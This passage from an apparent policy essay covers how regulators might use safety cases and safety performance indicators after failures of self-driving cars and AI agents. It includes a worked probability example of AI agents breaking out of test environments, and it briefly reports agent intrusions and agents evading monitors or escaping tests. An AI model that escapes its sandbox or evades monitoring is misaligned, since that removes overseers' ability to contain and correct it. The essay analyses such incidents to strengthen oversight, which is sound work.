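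The bill would also make companies report their mileage every quarter, which would give researchers the missing exposure figures. In exchange, states could no longer ban the sale of a self-driving car that has a safety case. Sidley thinks states might keep their powers over cars already in use, such as revoking an operating licence. California's order keeping Waymo off freeways could depend on that reading.

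A House panel approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, who had helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it. Opponents objected to its limits on state power and wanted more data from companies. The responsible committee had still not reached a bipartisan agreement by June, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The committee's leaders hoped to add the bill to a large highway bill, which already required safety cases for self-driving trucks. *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026) reported in July that the highway bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess.

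### Measurements tied to claims

The SELF DRIVE bill lists what a safety case must contain, including the manufacturer's criteria for acceptable performance. The list does not include a plan for cars that fail to meet those criteria on the road. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, addresses such failures with safety performance indicators.

An indicator consists of a measurement and a threshold, both tied to a claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of a case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident does not necessarily contradict that claim, so the company has to check the whole fleet's record to see whether it was the one incident allowed or part of a trend.

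UL 4600 does not let companies rely only on indicators that count past harm, such as injuries. They must also use indicators that count events that tend to come before harm. Waymo's injury rate did not reveal its trouble with closed freeway lanes, but counting cars that entered closed lanes would have revealed it in April 2026. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that developers should respond to every incident, including near misses, because they should not wait for several fatal crashes before fixing a new technology.

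When a safety performance indicator crosses its threshold, the company has to find the cause and respond. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, list possible responses, from revising the safety case or the software to lowering speeds, closing some areas to the cars or grounding the fleet. They also acknowledge that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within its threshold, and that no company can attach an indicator to every claim. They therefore suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. A serious accident that no indicator warned of shows that the company was measuring the wrong things.

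Companies could also choose thresholds that are easy to meet. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that under UL 4600, whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means. For the most serious harms, regulators would need to set the thresholds themselves.

### What to do after a failure

After a vivid failure, investigators should first identify which claim in the safety case it contradicts. Cruise's crash in San Francisco would have contradicted a claim that its cars stay still after hitting someone, but not a claim about how often they crash. If no claim covers the event, the safety case has left out a hazard, and no calculation is needed to show that. If a claim predicts how often such events happen, investigators can check whether there have been more than predicted. They should also check whether other systems share the cause.

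The findings then determine the response:

| Finding | Change to the safety case | Change to operations |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazard, within the predicted rate | Keep the claim and record the event | None |
| More events than predicted | Replace the claim with one that the data support | Restrict until the risk is acceptable |
| Hazard that the case left out | Add the hazard and look for similar gaps | Restrict the uses in which it arises |
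| Cause shared by many systems | Drop the assumption that they fail independently | Restrict every system with that cause |
| False or concealed evidence | Withdraw the case | Suspend until someone independent has checked the rest |

Suppose a developer claims that its AI agents break into other people's systems at most once per million runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 0.2 intrusions on average. If intrusions are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 per cent, so a single intrusion is compatible with the claim. The chance of three or more is 1 − e^(−0.2)(1 + 0.2 + 0.02), or about 0.1 per cent, so three independent intrusions would be strong evidence that the claim is false.

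As with Uber's cars, the chance that the claim is true also depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose a regulator thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the rate was one per million and a 10 per cent chance that it was ten per million. After one intrusion in 200,000 runs, the chance of the lower rate falls to 84 per cent. If there were three intrusions in those runs instead, it falls to 5 per cent.

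However, 200,000 runs are too few to show that the intrusion rate is no higher than one per million. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 million runs without an intrusion. The developer must therefore have relied mainly on an argument, for example that the agents run in a sealed environment with no internet access. If an agent gets out because the environment was not sealed, that argument has failed, even though one intrusion in 200,000 runs is consistent with the predicted rate.

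Suppose that all three intrusions came from a single test environment that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic traced the three incidents it disclosed in July to a similar problem, a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. The figure of 0.1 per cent would no longer apply, because it assumes that the intrusions were independent. If intrusions always came in threes, a rate of one intrusion per million runs would mean one group every 3 million runs. The chance of at least one group in 200,000 runs would then be about 6 per cent.

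The count is then weaker evidence against the claimed rate, but the safety case has a more serious problem because it depends on the false assumption that agents fail independently. The next shared fault could involve hundreds of agents at once, as the break-in at Hugging Face did.

A regulator who knows the cause also knows where to act. If 5,000 of the 200,000 runs took place in the faulty environment, the intrusion rate was 600 per million there and zero in the other runs, so the overall rate of 15 per million describes neither group. The regulator could stop tests in that environment, have the developer check its other environments for the same mistake, and let the rest of the work continue.

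### Designing the response in advance

A regulator that fixes its threshold before a failure can't loosen it for a favoured company or tighten it to satisfy an angry public. It also has to decide which mistakes it would rather make. If it restricts the agents after one intrusion in 200,000 runs, it has an 18 per cent chance of acting when the true rate is exactly one per million, and an 86 per cent chance when the rate is ten times higher. Waiting for a second intrusion would lower those chances to about 2 and 59 per cent. When a restriction does little harm and is easy to lift, acting after one intrusion is the better rule.

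Voluntary thresholds are easy to abandon. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the change, defends it partly by arguing that some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that people had relied on in making important decisions. A response chosen years ahead may prove unsuitable, but a company that can rewrite its own threshold is not bound by it. A legal threshold would also bind competitors, which would remove one reason for dropping it.

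The case for independent investigation is stronger, and some of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Its first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts containing another intrusion, from January 2026. Anthropic found them only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. An investigator with the legal power to demand records would not need the company's invitation.

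Emergency orders should be narrow and come up for renewal. Japan kept safe reactors closed along with dangerous ones for years, probably causing many deaths, whereas California's order against Waymo covers only freeways. Neither the closures nor the Waymo order had a fixed review date. An order could lapse after 90 days unless the regulator published its reasons for extending it. The decision whether to extend it should still depend on evidence that the fault is gone, since an announced repair may not work.

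Drafting rules before a crisis speeds up the response, but the rules may not fit the crisis that occurs. Existing guidelines helped the nuclear conventions follow quickly after Chernobyl, but the AI Kill Switch Act was written with a different failure in mind from the Hugging Face break-in. General powers are safer to prepare than remedies for a particular accident, because a regulator that can demand records, see the safety case and restrict part of an operation can use those powers whatever the cause.

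There is less evidence about scheduled reviews of permanent rules. A review after four years would have let Congress reconsider the security measures it passed after Flight 800, since investigators had by then ruled out a bomb. But rules that expire automatically could lapse just because people have forgotten the danger. The SELF DRIVE bill would end its mileage reports after five years whether or not anyone still needed them. A safer approach would be to keep a rule in force until someone decides to change it, and require the regulator to report on how it has worked.

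### Objections

A company can explain away almost any failure. It can call the event an edge case, as Cruise's chief executive did, or point out that it has already replaced the faulty software. Such explanations are sometimes true, so regulators can't dismiss them all, but they can ask the company to predict what will happen if its explanation is right. When Waymo issued a repair for closed lanes, it in effect predicted that the incidents would stop. They continued, and California took over the decision about returning to freeways. Other regulators could adopt the same rule and stop letting a company certify its next repair after a declared repair has failed.

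Catastrophes are harder to deal with because they may be too rare for anyone to measure their rate. If the chance of one were 1 per cent a year, ten years without any would still be 90 per cent likely and so would prove little. Regulators can count earlier steps towards a catastrophe, such as agents evading their monitors or escaping from tests, but this works only if they have identified the right steps. Google DeepMind's reviewers found routes to severe harm that began with ordinary unreliability, which tests for secret plotting would miss. For such dangers, the most useful part of the procedure is the search for hazards that the safety case left out, which depends more on judgement than on counting.

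Campaigners may also worry that public pressure for new rules will fade during a careful procedure. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, safety groups asked the Senate to wait for the investigation, and Congress ended the year without passing any law on self-driving cars. Britain avoided this after Piper Alpha by ordering emergency valves within about a year and changing the wider law later. Other governments could pair a quick temporary order with a legal deadline for the permanent rule.

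However, missing a deadline needs to have consequences. If NHTSA missed the SELF DRIVE bill's deadline for a safety-case standard, it would only have to send Congress a report explaining why. A stronger law could let the regulator keep renewing its temporary restriction until the permanent rule was ready. Companies would then have a reason to want the rule finished, though a regulator content with the restriction might not hurry to finish it.
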